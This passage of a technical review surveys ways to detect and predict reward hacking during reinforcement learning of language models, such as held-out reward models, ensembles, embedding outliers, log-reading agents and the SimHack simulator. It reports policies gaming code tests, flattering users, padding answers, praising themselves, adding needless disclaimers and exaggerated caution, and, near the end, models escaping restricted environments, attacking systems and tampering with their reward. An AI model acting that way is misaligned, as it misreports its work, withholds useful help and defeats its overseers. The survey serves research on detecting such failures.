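$$\hat r_1 = r^* + b + \varepsilon_1, \qquad \hat r_2 = r^* + b + \varepsilon_2$$

where r* is the true reward, b is the error that both models share, and ε₁ and ε₂ are their separate errors. Optimizing against the first model favors answers with high values of r*, b and ε₁, but not ε₂. The gap between the scores is ε₁ − ε₂, which doesn't show whether r* is rising or falling.

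In the earlier example with normally distributed errors, a held-out model with independent errors would give the best of 100 candidates an average score of 1.77, while the proxy would give it 3.55. With 1,000 candidates, the averages would be 2.29 and 4.58. The held-out averages equal the average true reward, which is still rising, so a developer who stopped because the gap between the two scores was growing would miss further improvement.

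It makes more sense to stop when the held-out score stops rising. If the held-out model's separate errors average out, its score follows r* + b, which peaks where r* does if b stays constant during optimization.

A growing shared error moves the apparent peak. For example, the best-of-n curve d(1 − 0.25d) peaks at 4 nats. If the shared error adds 0.1d², the held-out score follows d(1 − 0.15d) and peaks at about 11 nats, where 44% of the maximum true gain has been lost. If it adds 0.25d² or more, the held-out score never falls and the rule never triggers. Bai and colleagues say their experiments are not conclusive because the reward models trained on the two halves of the data may fail in the same ways. When they asked crowdworkers to compare policies from different stages of training, the ratings did not match the reward models' predictions.

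The developer should also keep the held-out model out of the training reward. Using its score to choose among 20 checkpoints optimizes against it only weakly, much like best-of-20 sampling, which has a KL divergence of only about 2 nats. Adding the score to the reward would let the policy exploit the held-out model's separate errors as well.

### Control scores in molecule design

Drug researchers use similar checks when they search for new molecules by computer. In *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, Renz and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers to predict whether a molecule is active against a biological target. They used one classifier's score to guide molecule generators and kept two others as controls. They trained the first control on the same molecules with a different random seed, and the second on the other half of the data.

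As the optimization score rose, the control scores leveled off far below it and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues recommended ending the optimization when the control scores stop increasing.

In *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) checked whether the optimization and control scores agreed before optimization. They set aside a tenth of the molecules and trained new classifiers on the rest. For one target, EGFR, the set-aside molecules with the highest optimization scores received between 0.5 and 0.6, but the control classifier, trained on the other half of the remaining molecules, gave them less than 0.2. A generator that found more molecules of this kind would produce the same gap without exploiting anything.

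Langevin and colleagues then calculated the range of control scores to expect from this initial disagreement, and the scores during optimization did not fall below it. When they built two tasks on which the classifiers agreed much more from the start, the failure disappeared. They note that this doesn't rule out exploitation in the original tasks, where some of the generated molecules were unstable or impossible to make.

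The original datasets were small, with 667 to 842 molecules each, of which 40 to 140 were active. A control classifier trained on half of a dataset may have as few as 20 active molecules to learn from and may not recognize others. Its score could level off while the generated molecules are still improving, and the stopping rule would then trigger too early. Langevin and colleagues point out that holding back data also weakens the classifier that guides the search.

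A developer can avoid some of these false alarms by comparing the two models on untouched data before optimization begins. A gap between them is then a warning only if it is larger than the usual gap at the same proxy score. But the control scores are still predictions, and only laboratory tests could show where real activity peaked.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

A developer can also train several reward models on all the comparisons, instead of splitting them, and track how much the models' scores differ. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues trained five models on the same data, varying only the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the data.

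The researchers used the ensemble in three ways. They optimized the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \hat r_i(y) - \lambda\,\operatorname{Var}_i\bigl[\hat r_i(y)\bigr]$$

When PPO maximized the plain average, the variance among the five scores almost tripled during training. With a quarter of the preference labels flipped, the variance started much higher and grew about 2.5 times. When training penalized the variance, it grew by only about 20%.

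Disagreement therefore tends to rise with optimization, but these figures don't establish how much disagreement should stop training. A level that would be alarming with clean labels might be normal at the start of training with noisy ones. Penalizing disagreement also makes it less useful as an independent alarm, because the policy learns to avoid answers on which the models differ and may settle on errors they share.

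Coste and colleagues used the ensemble mainly to improve the reward, not to decide when to stop. They extended one experiment from 3,000 PPO steps to 10,000 and found that the gold score stayed close to its highest level. They concluded that ensembling "removes the need for early stopping".

The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the long runs also used a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. Without a KL penalty, PPO still overoptimized against the ensemble's lowest score and against its average score with a disagreement penalty, though less than against a single reward model. In their main PPO comparison, Coste and colleagues chose the KL penalty that gave each method the best final gold score, which requires measuring the true objective. The ensemble still clearly helped, since preventing overoptimization with a single reward model took a KL penalty 20 times as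 large, which noticeably reduced performance.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because the members can all make similar errors. If all five models in an ensemble overrate a confident answer by one point, the variance of their scores doesn't change, and the lowest score is still one point too high. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately generalized better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, but their members still shared some errors.

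### Distance from familiar answers

Reward models are often less reliable on answers unlike those in their training data, so unfamiliar answers can be a warning sign. As a simple check for this, Bai and colleagues compared the scores of a policy's answers with the scores in the comparison data, separately for helpfulness and harmlessness.

The policy's harmlessness score was in the upper tail of the comparison data, while its helpfulness score was within the usual range. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had overoptimized harmlessness and probably underoptimized helpfulness. Consistent with this, earlier policies had often responded to mildly sensitive questions with exaggerated advice to seek professional help.

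But successful optimization also produces unusually high scores. In the earlier example, where true reward was u − u¹⁰⁰, true reward peaked when the winner's average percentile was 91. When the flaw was rarer (u − u¹⁰⁰⁰⁰), it peaked at the 99th percentile, so no single percentile is right for both.

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, instead measured unfamiliarity inside the reward model. The model converts each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and computes the score as a weighted sum of them. For an answer with embedding e, the uncertainty is

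$$U = c\,\sqrt{e^{\top} M^{-1} e}, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_i e_i e_i^{\top}$$

The sum covers the embeddings of all answers in the comparisons, c is a constant, and λ is a small number that keeps the matrix invertible. Suppose 10,000 training embeddings of length 1 point in one direction and four point in a perpendicular direction. Ignoring λ, a new embedding of length 1 has an uncertainty of c/100 if it points in the first direction and c/2 if it points in the second. The formula comes from a bound on the reward model's error, but the proof assumes an infinitely wide network.

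Zhang, Ton and colleagues tested several signals on the same PPO runs, with a 7-billion-parameter proxy and a 13-billion-parameter gold model. They recorded samples every ten steps on chat requests and Reddit posts. Uncertainty computed from the embeddings rose with the gap between proxy and gold scores. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models tracked the gap less well, and on the Reddit posts it didn't rise steadily as the gap grew. Using five such models didn't fix this.

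A signal that tracks the gap between proxy and true reward has the same limitation as the difference between two reward models, since the gap can grow while true performance is still improving. It can also miss errors that are common in the training comparisons. If thousands of comparisons reward overconfident prose, confident answers get low uncertainty because the data cover them well, even though their scores are inflated.

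### Outliers in a reward model's representation

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, used the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP) to stop training early. MOP is the share of the policy's answers that look statistically unusual compared with the starting policy's.

They first train a special reward model, InfoRM, which compresses each answer into a vector s of 128 or 256 numbers. Its training objective favors vectors that predict human preferences and penalizes other information about the answer. The researchers then calculate the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of these vectors for the starting policy's answers. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new answer is

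$$D^2 = (s-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(s-\mu)$$

This distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the starting policy's answers vary little. If the vectors are normally distributed, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives the probability of a distance at least as large as a given answer's. Miao and colleagues count an answer as an outlier if this probability is below 0.01. With 128 numbers per vector, D² averages 128 for the starting policy's answers, and the cutoff is about 168.

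The 0.01 threshold applies to individual answers and is not a stopping level for MOP. If the assumptions hold, about 1% of the starting policy's answers exceed the cutoff, so MOP starts near 1%. The developer still has to decide how far MOP may rise before training stops.

Miao and colleagues tested the metric on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. When they trained against an ordinary reward model, MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply. They also asked GPT-4 to identify hacked answers by looking for severe repetition, excessive caution and departures from the question. Across 15 datasets, these answers lay much farther from the starting distribution than other answers.

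This is evidence that MOP can detect recognizable exploits, but exploitation doesn't necessarily start at the peak. The distance also doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones, so a policy that learned an unusual but better way of answering could raise MOP too. In these experiments, answers that GPT-4 labeled normal mostly stayed close to the starting distribution.

For the early-stopping test, Miao and colleagues trained Llama2-7B against an ordinary reward model and used MOP to decide when to stop. On two sets of requests, GPT-4 rated the resulting policy well above one trained without early stopping. It also did better than a policy trained with a KL penalty. The paper doesn't report the MOP value at which training stopped. Outperforming a run that has gone far past its peak is also a fairly easy test, because many stopping points could pass it.

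GPT-4 judged both which answers were hacked and which policy was better. Miao and colleagues showed it each pair of answers in both orders to reduce its bias toward a particular position. Zhang, Ton and colleagues considered this bias serious enough that they added human labels to their own evaluation. Swapping the order doesn't remove other biases, such as a preference for confident prose, which GPT-4 might share with the original raters.

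Some further evidence supports MOP. Miao and colleagues used it to choose how strongly InfoRM compresses answers and how strongly training penalizes outliers. In both cases, the value they chose was 0.1, which also gave the best win rates according to GPT-4. But small declines may be harder to detect. They describe MOP as consistently low for policies trained with InfoRM, yet GPT-4's ratings of these policies on harmlessness requests declined somewhat late in training.

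Using MOP means training InfoRM on the comparisons, even if only as a monitor. A developer can't simply apply the metric to an existing reward model, because Miao and colleagues found that outliers in an ordinary model's representation didn't reliably correspond to hacked answers.

### Stopping when the labels are noisy

All these signals depend on comparisons that may contain mistakes, but research on classifiers shows that random mistakes need not prevent early stopping. Ideally, training stops when accuracy on a clean validation set peaks, but clean labels can be expensive. In *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, Toner (2024) studied classifiers trained on partly incorrect labels and found that, in many typical settings, monitoring accuracy on held-out labels with the same kind of noise works almost as well.

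A simple case shows why. Suppose a classifier predicts which of two answers is better, and each validation label is wrong with probability η, whatever the answers are. If the classifier's true accuracy is a, its measured accuracy is

$$(1-\eta)\,a + \eta\,(1-a) = \eta + (1-2\eta)\,a$$

Measured accuracy rises with true accuracy whenever fewer than half of the labels are wrong, so both peak at the same step. With 25% of labels wrong, true accuracies of 70% and 80% are measured as 60% and 65%. The difference is half as large, so detecting it takes roughly four times as many labels.

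Systematic mistakes are more harmful. Suppose raters choose the longer but worse answer in 30% of pairs and the better answer in the rest. A classifier that always picks the better answer agrees with the raters on 70% of pairs. One that has also learned their preference for length can agree with them on all pairs, although it is right on only 70%. Early stopping based on the raters' labels would favor the second classifier.

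Even when mistakes are purely random, this method shows when to stop training the reward model, not when to stop optimizing the policy. The validation answers come from an earlier policy and don't change as the new one moves away from them. Coste and colleagues found that a reward model's validation loss did not predict how well it withstood optimization. In one best-of-n comparison, the model with the highest loss did not lead to overoptimization, while others with lower losses did. To apply Toner's idea to the policy, the developer would need new labels on its current answers, and those labels would be a noisy measurement of the true objective.

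### Several signals on the same runs

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes a shift from simple statistics, such as KL divergence, to signals inside the reward model. Two other 2026 papers compare some of these options directly.

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) describes an image generator trained on several rewards at once. Human experts judged that it began to exploit one of them, HPS, at step 200. The researchers generated 50 images per prompt and tested whether the average reward, the spread of rewards or the KL divergence from a reference distribution could detect the exploitation.

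The average and the spread varied too much between prompts to support a general threshold. KL divergence spiked for all the rewards at the same time, so it didn't reveal which one was at fault. That may be enough for a developer who only wants to stop training, but not for one who wants to repair the reward. The researchers' own detector, a "knowledge-driven agent", identified both the time and the source of the hacking, using knowledge about hacking beyond the reward statistics.

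*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) compares a reward model's scores with its internal representation. The researchers studied three known exploits: flattering the user, writing long answers and gaming code tests. Among answers that scored above 0.85, exploiting and genuine ones had similar scores but separated clearly along a direction in the reward model's internal representation. The last column of the table shows the share of the policy's outputs that this internal check eventually flagged.

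| Exploit | Genuine answers scoring above 0.85 | Exploiting answers scoring above 0.85 | Share of outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 32 | 74 | 26% |
| Length | 10 | 109 | 40% |
| Gaming code tests | 2 | 303 | 42% |

The exploiting answers formed a growing subgroup, while the policy's other outputs did not shift in the same way. Checking each answer can therefore detect exploitation that barely changes the average over all answers. But finding the peak is harder than identifying these exploits. The researchers knew which exploits they were studying, and a developer would still have to weigh the harm from flagged answers against any improvement in the others.

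The table lists the main signals with their assumptions and weaknesses.

| Signal | What it assumes | Evidence | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out reward model | The two models' errors are mostly independent | Bai and colleagues saw scores separate late in training; Renz and colleagues saw control scores level off | Shared errors delay or hide the peak, and too little data can cause an early plateau |
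| Ensemble disagreement | Members make different mistakes | Coste and colleagues saw variance rise up to threefold | Shared errors are invisible, and the normal level depends on label noise |
| Scores beyond the usual range | The reward model is reliable only within that range | Bai and colleagues saw it for harmlessness, along with exaggerated caution | Successful optimization also raises scores |
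| Unfamiliar embeddings | The reward model's errors are largest on unfamiliar answers | Zhang, Ton and colleagues found that uncertainty rose with the gap between proxy and gold scores | Biases that are common in the comparisons look familiar |
| Mahalanobis outliers | Harmful answers look unlike the starting policy's | Miao and colleagues improved GPT-4 ratings by stopping early | There is no general stopping level, and ordinary reward models don't give reliable outliers |
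| Accuracy on noisy held-out labels | Labeling mistakes are random | Toner got nearly optimal stopping for classifiers | Systematic bias misleads it, and it doesn't track the policy's new answers |
| KL divergence | Harmful changes move the policy unusually far | *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* reports sharp spikes | It doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones or identify the faulty reward |

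## Can exploitation be dated from training logs or predicted before training?

In controlled experiments, the start of exploitation can be dated from training logs and predicted before training, as long as someone can recognize the exploit. An AI agent reading the logs dated it to within 16 steps in five of six runs, and a simulator predicted it with an average error of about 11%. Neither method finds the peak of true performance, which can come before or after exploitation starts.

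### Dating onset with a known bias

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* studies training in which a language model acts as judge and scores each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. Judges of this kind have biases, and normally nobody can separate the points an answer earns through quality from those it earns through a bias. The researchers therefore built an environment called CHERRL, in which they add a bias themselves. One judge gives a clean score between 0 and 1 for meeting the rubric. A second judge looks only for a chosen shortcut, such as a sentence in which the answer praises itself. The policy, a model with 4 billion parameters, trains on the sum

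$$\text{proxy score} = \text{clean score} + 0.5\,b$$

where b is 1 if the answer contains the shortcut and 0 otherwise. The clean judge may have biases too, but in a check of 24 training steps its scores differed from the researchers' own by only 0.095 on average.

CHERRL dates onset to the first training step that meets two conditions. The average gap between proxy and clean scores must reach a threshold of 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12. Since the shortcut adds 0.5 to an answer's proxy score, a gap of 0.10 means that 20% of all answers contain it. The shortcut must also appear in at least 15%, 20%, 25% or 30% of the answers with a proxy score of 0.99 or more. The researchers smooth both measures over five steps, find the onset for each of the twelve pairs of thresholds, and use the most common result as the reference onset.

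| Task | Shortcut | Reference onset (step) | Range over the twelve pairs | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Friendly closing | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| Health questions | Particular words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Following instructions | Particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Following instructions | Fixed format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
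| Following instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

Most onsets hardly depend on the thresholds. The exception is the fixed format, which spread so slowly that its onset can shift by 142 steps depending on the thresholds. This format was also hard for the policy to produce. When the researchers asked for it directly, the untrained model got it right in 66% of attempts, compared with at least 95% for the other shortcuts.

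Two of the eight combinations of task and shortcut produced no exploitation: the friendly closing in instruction following and the fixed format in health answers. The researchers suspect these shortcuts are so rare in those tasks that the policy would need a longer run to discover them.

### Which shortcuts a policy finds first

The odds ratio in the table compares the odds of a shortcut appearing in good answers with its odds of appearing in bad ones during the first 60 steps. If 20% of good answers and 30% of bad ones contain the shortcut, the odds are 0.25 and 0.43, and the ratio is 0.58. A ratio above 1 means that the shortcut is more common in good answers.

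Shortcuts with higher ratios tended to be exploited earlier. One plausible reason is that training reinforces whole answers, so a shortcut that often appears in good answers is reinforced with them. Self-praise appeared mostly in bad answers at first, and the policy took more than 450 steps to exploit it on each task.

The evidence for this link is weaker than it looks in the table. The researchers repeated two of the runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 and concluded that the link held, but their figures show the opposite order. With a bonus of 0.3, the particular words in health answers had a lower ratio than the fixed format (0.79 against 0.88) but an earlier onset (step 133 against step 316). The order was also reversed with a bonus of 1.0, and with the original bonus when the researchers measured the ratio over 30 steps instead of 60. The two runs used different tasks, which may explain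 the reversal, but in that case the ratio can't predict onset across tasks.

Bonus size had a clearer effect. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset for the particular words from step 133 to step 70.

### An agent that reads the log

Developers don't normally have a clean score, so the researchers built a Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA), a language model with tools for searching a training log. It can access the prompts, answers, rubrics and total proxy scores at each step, but not the clean score or the bias.

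RHDA compares early answers with late ones to identify a possible shortcut. It then measures how often this shortcut appears at several training steps and searches more closely where the frequency rises. In one health run, it found that answers increasingly ended with an invitation to "feel free" to ask more, and traced the rise to step 91, the same step as the reference onset.

The table compares RHDA with other detectors on the six runs. The general coding agents could also search the log and write programs, but lacked RHDA's tools and search procedure. The fixed monitors read three answers, with the policy's reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps.

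| Detector | Total distance from the reference onsets | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-plus | 120 steps | 0 |
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-397B | 167 steps | 0 |
| General coding agent with Qwen3.5-plus | 198 steps | 0 |
| General coding agents with three Claude models | 269 to 420 steps | 0 |
| Fixed monitor | 217 steps over three runs | 3 |
| Fixed monitor that also sees the proxy scores | 300 steps over three runs | 3 |

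Of the 120 steps, 82 come from the fixed-format run, where RHDA's estimate of 383 is still within the range of plausible onsets. The fixed monitors missed all three health runs. A friendly closing looks harmless in any single answer and becomes suspicious only when it spreads, which a monitor that judges each step separately can't detect. The monitors also used far fewer tokens, about 0.1 million per run compared with RHDA's 1.7 million, though RHDA still cost only about five cents per run.

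Dating exploitation requires comparing different stages of training. An early version that used a weaker model looked mainly at the first and last checkpoints of one run. It recognized the exploitation but dated it to step 631, the end of the log, instead of step 116.

RHDA analyzed complete logs after training had ended. That is enough for a developer who wants to return to a saved checkpoint, but it doesn't show how soon the agent would raise an alarm during a run. All six test runs contained exploitation, so the results don't measure how often it would raise false alarms on healthy runs. The agent can also date exploitation correctly but misidentify the cause. One version dated the self-praise in health answers to within a step but attributed it to a format template, so a developer who trusted it would have repaired the wrong flaw after returning to the correct checkpoint.

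### Is a rare exploit a safe one?

A developer who wants to predict onset before training might start by measuring how often the untrained model already produces the exploit. Prime Intellect, an AI company, tested this in *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) with a 1-billion-parameter model that wrote stories about an ancient forest. In each run, the company secretly rewarded a different word and counted the training steps until half of the stories contained it.

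| Rewarded word | Tuesday | Copper | Ocean | Midnight | Forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of stories before training | 0.16% | 0.31% | 0.47% | 1.56% | 7.81% |
| Steps until half contained it | more than 100 | 45 | 44 | 18 | 11 |

Rarer words took longer, but none was rare enough to be safe. "Tuesday" had reached 47.7% when the run ended at step 100.

Exploitation also spread faster when the real task was harder. In another experiment, Prime Intellect rewarded the word "silver" in short texts that also had to meet explicit requirements. The word appeared in half of the texts after 77 steps when the model could steadily improve at the task, but after 38 when texts earned task points only by meeting every requirement, which they almost never did. In that case, nearly all texts earned the same task reward, so the hidden word accounted for most of the difference between high and low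 scores.

*SimHack* found that how often a model exploits a loophole before training isn't enough to predict onset. Some models that started with a higher rate took longer to reach the point where half of their outputs exploited the loophole. This is consistent with the forest experiment, which changed the word but kept the model and training settings the same. A useful prediction has to account for those settings.

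### Simulating a run before training

SimHack predicts when a given training recipe will lead a model to exploit a loophole in at least half of its outputs. A recipe is a starting model, an order of problems and settings such as the learning rate. The test case is programming, with two loopholes. The model can write its own version of the function that tests its code, or it can pass by memorizing the examples in the problem statement.

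The simulator ignores the model's billions of weights. For each programming problem, it tracks only the probabilities that an output is correct, exploits the loophole or does neither. It makes a prediction as follows:

1. Sample outputs from the untrained model to estimate the three probabilities for each problem.
2. Follow the recipe's order of problems and randomly draw as many outcomes for each as the recipe specifies.
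3. Compare each outcome's reward with the average for the same problem, as the real training algorithm does.
4. Update the probabilities for all problems, then repeat from step 2 until the simulated run ends.

The update works on log-odds. For each problem, let Δ be the change since the start of training in the log-odds of exploiting the loophole rather than doing neither. Leaving out some smoothing between steps, the update is

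$$\Delta_{t+1} = \Delta_t + \eta_t\,(A_t\,\Delta_t + b_t)$$

where η depends on the learning rate. The factor A strengthens or weakens a change that has already begun, and b adds a new push. Correct answers have an equation of the same form. Both A and b depend on the outcomes just drawn, including those for other problems, so an exploit that succeeds on one problem can spread to the rest. SimHack learns the strength of these influences from a few complete training runs, which it calls reference runs.

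Log-odds also help explain why exploitation can seem to appear suddenly. Suppose a model solves a problem in 30% of attempts and exploits the loophole in 1%. If only the exploit's Δ changes, an increase of 3 raises the exploit's share of attempts to 17%, and an increase of 5 raises it to 60%.

Sampling more outputs per problem can make exploitation start earlier, because a rare exploit is more likely to appear and earn a reward. An exploit with a 1% chance per output appears at least once in 15% of batches of 16 outputs and in 47% of batches of 64.

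### How accurate are the predictions?

*SimHack* recorded 325 training runs with 33 recipes, which took about 9,000 GPU-hours. The main test fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then predicted onset for eight recipes with a 4-billion-parameter model, simulating each recipe 100 times.

They also trained the larger model ten times with each recipe. Five of these runs provided the onsets to predict, and the other five provided a rival prediction. The researchers repeated this with 100 random splits.

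| | SimHack | Five real runs of the same recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Rank correlation between predicted and actual median onsets | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Loss for predicting an early onset (20th percentile) | 7.9% | 8.3% |

A simulation can predict onset better than real runs of the same recipe because onset varies a lot from run to run. The median of five real runs is therefore imprecise, while the simulator can average over many runs with little compute.

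Both methods had zero error on one recipe, which used a low learning rate, probably because exploitation never reached half of the outputs. In such runs, the researchers recorded the last step as the onset. Without this recipe, SimHack still has the lower average error, at 12.9% compared with 26.9%.

The advantage nearly disappears for early onsets. A cautious developer would care more about the 20th percentile, the step by which a fifth of runs have reached onset, than about the median. At the 20th percentile, SimHack did worse than the five real runs for three of the eight recipes.

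The researchers also used SimHack to look for a better order of training problems. They designed several orders by hand and tested the four that looked most promising in simulation in real training runs. On average, these runs trained 96.6% longer before onset than runs with four standard orders. Before onset, their rate of correct solutions without exploits was also 4.7% higher in relative terms.

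The size of the delay depends partly on the comparison. The four standard orders were random, easy problems first, exploit-prone problems first and exploit-prone problems last. Exploitation began relatively early when easy problems came first, possibly because the hard problems at the end offered few correct solutions to compete with the exploit. The delay compared with a random order alone could therefore differ from 96.6%.

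### What the methods need to know

Both methods work only if someone can recognize the exploit. RHDA has to discover the shortcut on its own, which it can do only if the shortcut leaves a visible pattern in the answers.

SimHack also needs reference runs on the same set of problems and a detector that labels every output. Its ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, while one run of the larger model took about 49. Not counting the compute for sampling the untrained model, the method uses less compute than it saves if it replaces at least three full runs of the larger model.

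The detector is a harder requirement to meet, because SimHack's detector runs each program on a full set of tests and so measures true performance as well as exploitation. A developer with the same tests could plot the share of correct programs during training and look for the peak directly. SimHack would still help developers choose a recipe before training, but it has not been shown to work without measurements of the true objective.

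A developer may be able to build a cheaper detector before the exploit appears. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) had a separate language model write examples of programmers who used known loopholes, considered but rejected them, or never thought of them. The paper then trained a detector on GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity as it processed these texts. GPT-OSS-20B itself practically never exploited the loopholes.

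After 360 steps of reinforcement learning, the model often exploited the loopholes. Among 553 responses, the unchanged detector caught every one that exploited a loophole and wrongly flagged 14 others, though in ten of those the model's reasoning contained passages related to exploiting the tests. The method still requires the developer to anticipate the exploit, and the test covered only one later version of the model, so it didn't show when the exploitation began.

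It is also unclear how well the two main studies apply to other models, since both trained only Qwen3 models with at most 4 billion parameters. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found it unexpectedly difficult to produce exploitation with reinforcement learning. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen3 models tend not to generalize exploitation from one coding problem to another. GPT-OSS models generalized it much more readily in the group's fine-tuning experiments. SimHack would need new reference runs to estimate how quickly exploits spread in a model like GPT-OSS.

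### Why onset and peak come apart

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* describes a 14-billion-parameter model trained to write code against an incomplete set of tests with three loopholes. The model's pass rate on the full tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and later fell to 12%. Exploitation first reached a quarter of outputs in two consecutive evaluations after this peak, at about step 164.

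The paper counts a program as an exploit if it scores at least 80% on the incomplete tests and less than 10% on the full ones. Before exploits became dominant, the model wrote more programs that passed the incomplete tests but only some of the full ones. Such programs can lower true performance without counting as exploits.

The researchers also looked for an earlier warning. At each checkpoint, they showed the model a fixed set of exploiting programs and asked whether each solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and why. The share of cases in which the model answered all three questions well crossed 35% near step 124, about 40 steps before exploitation onset but about 24 steps after the peak.

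The measure helped predict exploitation. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5% of outputs were exploits, the exploit rate 20 steps later was 37% for those with high scores on the questions and 5% for those with low scores. The 35% threshold is less certain because the researchers chose it to describe runs they had already seen.

Exploits that replace failed programs can produce the opposite order, because they don't reduce the number of correct programs. Suppose a model solves 40% of problems. Exploits could replace failures until they make up half of its outputs, while the share of correct programs rises to 45%. SimHack would report an onset even though true performance was still improving.

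*Countdown-Code* (2026) found that, in another programming task, cheating began as true reward leveled off in two models and as it dropped in two others. In CHERRL, the effect on quality depended on which shortcut the model learned. The starting model scored 42.8 on the health benchmark, and training without a bias raised this to 47.4. Models that learned to exploit particular words or a friendly closing still improved, to 44.4 and 43.2, but the one that learned self-praise fell to 36.1.

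Onset is harder to date when nobody has planted the exploit, because whoever monitors the run must first work out what to look for. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on medical rubrics improved on a separate health benchmark until about step 240, when it scored 31.2%. By step 600, its benchmark score had fallen by about three points, while its proxy score had risen to 72%. A similar run on science questions lost 22 points.

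### Runs that developers rolled back

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company discarded three days of a large reinforcement learning run on its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs of exploitation. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic changed the training environments and resumed from a checkpoint that had not yet learned these habits.

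This case shows that developers act on the onset of exploitation in practice. Because these signs were recognizable behaviors rather than a measured fall in performance, it doesn't show whether the model's true performance had peaked. With an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic noticed the tendency to exploit rewards only near the end of training.

By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating training environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes to them for about a month and flagged more than 10% for problems that included exploitable rewards, broken tasks and configuration errors. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer. Later in the year, after Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests, the company paused its higher-risk training environments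 for several weeks. In a follow-up, Anthropic wrote that its checks before release had not indicated misalignment this severe.

A developer may want to stop training when exploitation begins, even if task performance is still rising. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments with exploitable flaws. In simulations, the model broke out of its restricted environment and attacked other computer systems, and it was willing to tamper with its own reward. Before this training, the model did not misbehave to the same degree.

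Repairing the reward and continuing training may not undo what the model has learned. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, the researchers took a model that exploited the tests in 40% of its outputs and switched it to a reward based on the full tests. Exploitation fell to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%. When they restored the flawed reward after 80 steps, exploitation returned to a quarter of outputs in 22 steps, whereas reaching that level the first time had taken 164.
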